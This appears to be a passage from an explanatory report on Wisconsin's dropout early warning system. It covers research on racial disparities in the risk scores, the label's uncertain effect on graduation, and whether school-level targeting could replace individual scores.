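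Perdomo and colleagues identify a different disadvantage for non-White students. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White students scored around 35 and non-White students closer to 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, though both groups were at equal risk.

In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a Wisconsin high school, argue that the label discourages students who are already struggling and that the state should not use race to predict their future. The department's guide for schools didn't mention that race, gender and family income were important inputs. A readable model would have made this obvious, and parents or teachers could have challenged their use years earlier.

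The department's spokesperson denied that the analysis was racist, calling it "math that reflects our systems", and said The Markup had misunderstood how the system worked. In October 2023, six months after the investigation, Wisconsin DPI told districts that it was pausing the system to explore tools that met schools' current needs. Its letter didn't mention the findings on race. The department has not brought back the scores, and its website still has a notice that it is evaluating the future of its early warning systems.

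### What a high-risk label changed

Students with a high-risk label graduate less often than others, so comparing the two groups can't show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. With a margin of 3, a student who scored 75.4 was labelled high risk and one who scored 75.6 was labelled moderate risk. The two are otherwise almost identical, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label and any help that came with it.

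The researchers used students within one point of the cut-off, from districts that had logged in to see the scores at least once a year. They estimated that changing a label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. The estimated effect of changing a label from low to moderate risk was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

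An effect of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the first comparison included only 1,888 students, and a study would need roughly four times as many to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size. The estimate also fell to 2.4 points when the researchers included students within two points of the cut-off. The Markup overstated the study's findings when it summarized them as showing that the system had "no effect".

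The design also measures only the label's effect on students near the cut-off, so it can't show whether a counsellor helped a student who scored 30.

### Helping schools instead of individual students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two models with the same method on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the available data, while the other used only information about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local income, so it gave all eighth-graders in the same school and year the same score. They compared the 11% of students whom each model ranked lowest, matching the share that the state labelled high risk.

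| Students ranked lowest | All information | Schools and districts only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual information raised the predictions' AUC by 0.082, from about 0.80 to 0.89. That increase is four times the gap between the decision tree and the neural network for quiz logs.

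The researchers argue that this accuracy makes no difference to how many students graduate. Suppose a programme raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any student whose chance was below 95%. Each model would select about 4,400 of the 40,000 students, and the programme would produce about 220 extra graduates in either group.

This conclusion depends on how the help works. If the programme instead enabled one in eight students who would otherwise not graduate to do so, it would produce about 215 extra graduates in the group chosen with individual information and 176 in the other, so the more accurate model would be 22% better. But students who are closer to graduating may respond better to help, which would favour the simpler approach. Nobody has measured which is true in Wisconsin.

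School and district information predicts dropout well in Wisconsin because the state is highly segregated by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Directing money to those schools, rather than to individually flagged students, could also pay for school-wide changes such as smaller classes. But struggling students in successful districts would get less attention. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying the result to places with a different demographic mix, such as New York City.

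In 2011, before Wisconsin built its dropout warning system, the state's education department requested $20 million for grants to struggling districts, but the governor cut the money from the budget, according to The Markup.

The experiment suggests that a state could justify its choices to the public by naming the schools that need help and publishing their graduation rates. It doesn't compare readable models with opaque ones, because the model based on schools and districts was a large collection of decision trees.

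### When extra accuracy helps students

A more accurate model helps a student only if it changes who gets help and that help works. Moving a student from 40th to 20th place on a list makes no difference if the counsellor has time for 50 students, but if the counsellor has time for only 30, the student now gets a meeting. In Wisconsin, the missing records make it impossible to tell whether schools did too little or did the wrong things.

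Randomised trials suggest that the help that follows a warning is often the weak point. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in which about half of 73 schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and the share of students with low grades had not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that these systems can also reduce course failure. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, led to similar conclusions.

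*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) goes further, arguing that decision systems that only optimise predictive accuracy should count as illegitimate unless their developers show how they avoid a set of recurring flaws. The Wisconsin case supports putting that burden on developers, since the state used its system for a decade before anyone published a large evaluation of its effect on graduation.

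It is tempting to conclude that Chicago succeeded because its rule was readable and Wisconsin failed because its model was not. But the two systems differ in many other ways:

- Chicago used current grades and attendance, while Wisconsin relied on the previous year's data.
- Chicago held schools accountable for the on-track rate and arranged coaching for some of them.
- Wisconsin already graduated about 90% of its students, so it had much less room to improve than Chicago.
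- The evidence for Chicago comes mostly from trends over time, while the Wisconsin estimate comes from a stricter comparison of similar students.

Wisconsin's overall trend also looks encouraging, with its graduation rate reaching a record 92% in 2024–25, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. That doesn't show that the system worked, or that it was useless, since most of those students started ninth grade in 2021, when schools could still see the scores.
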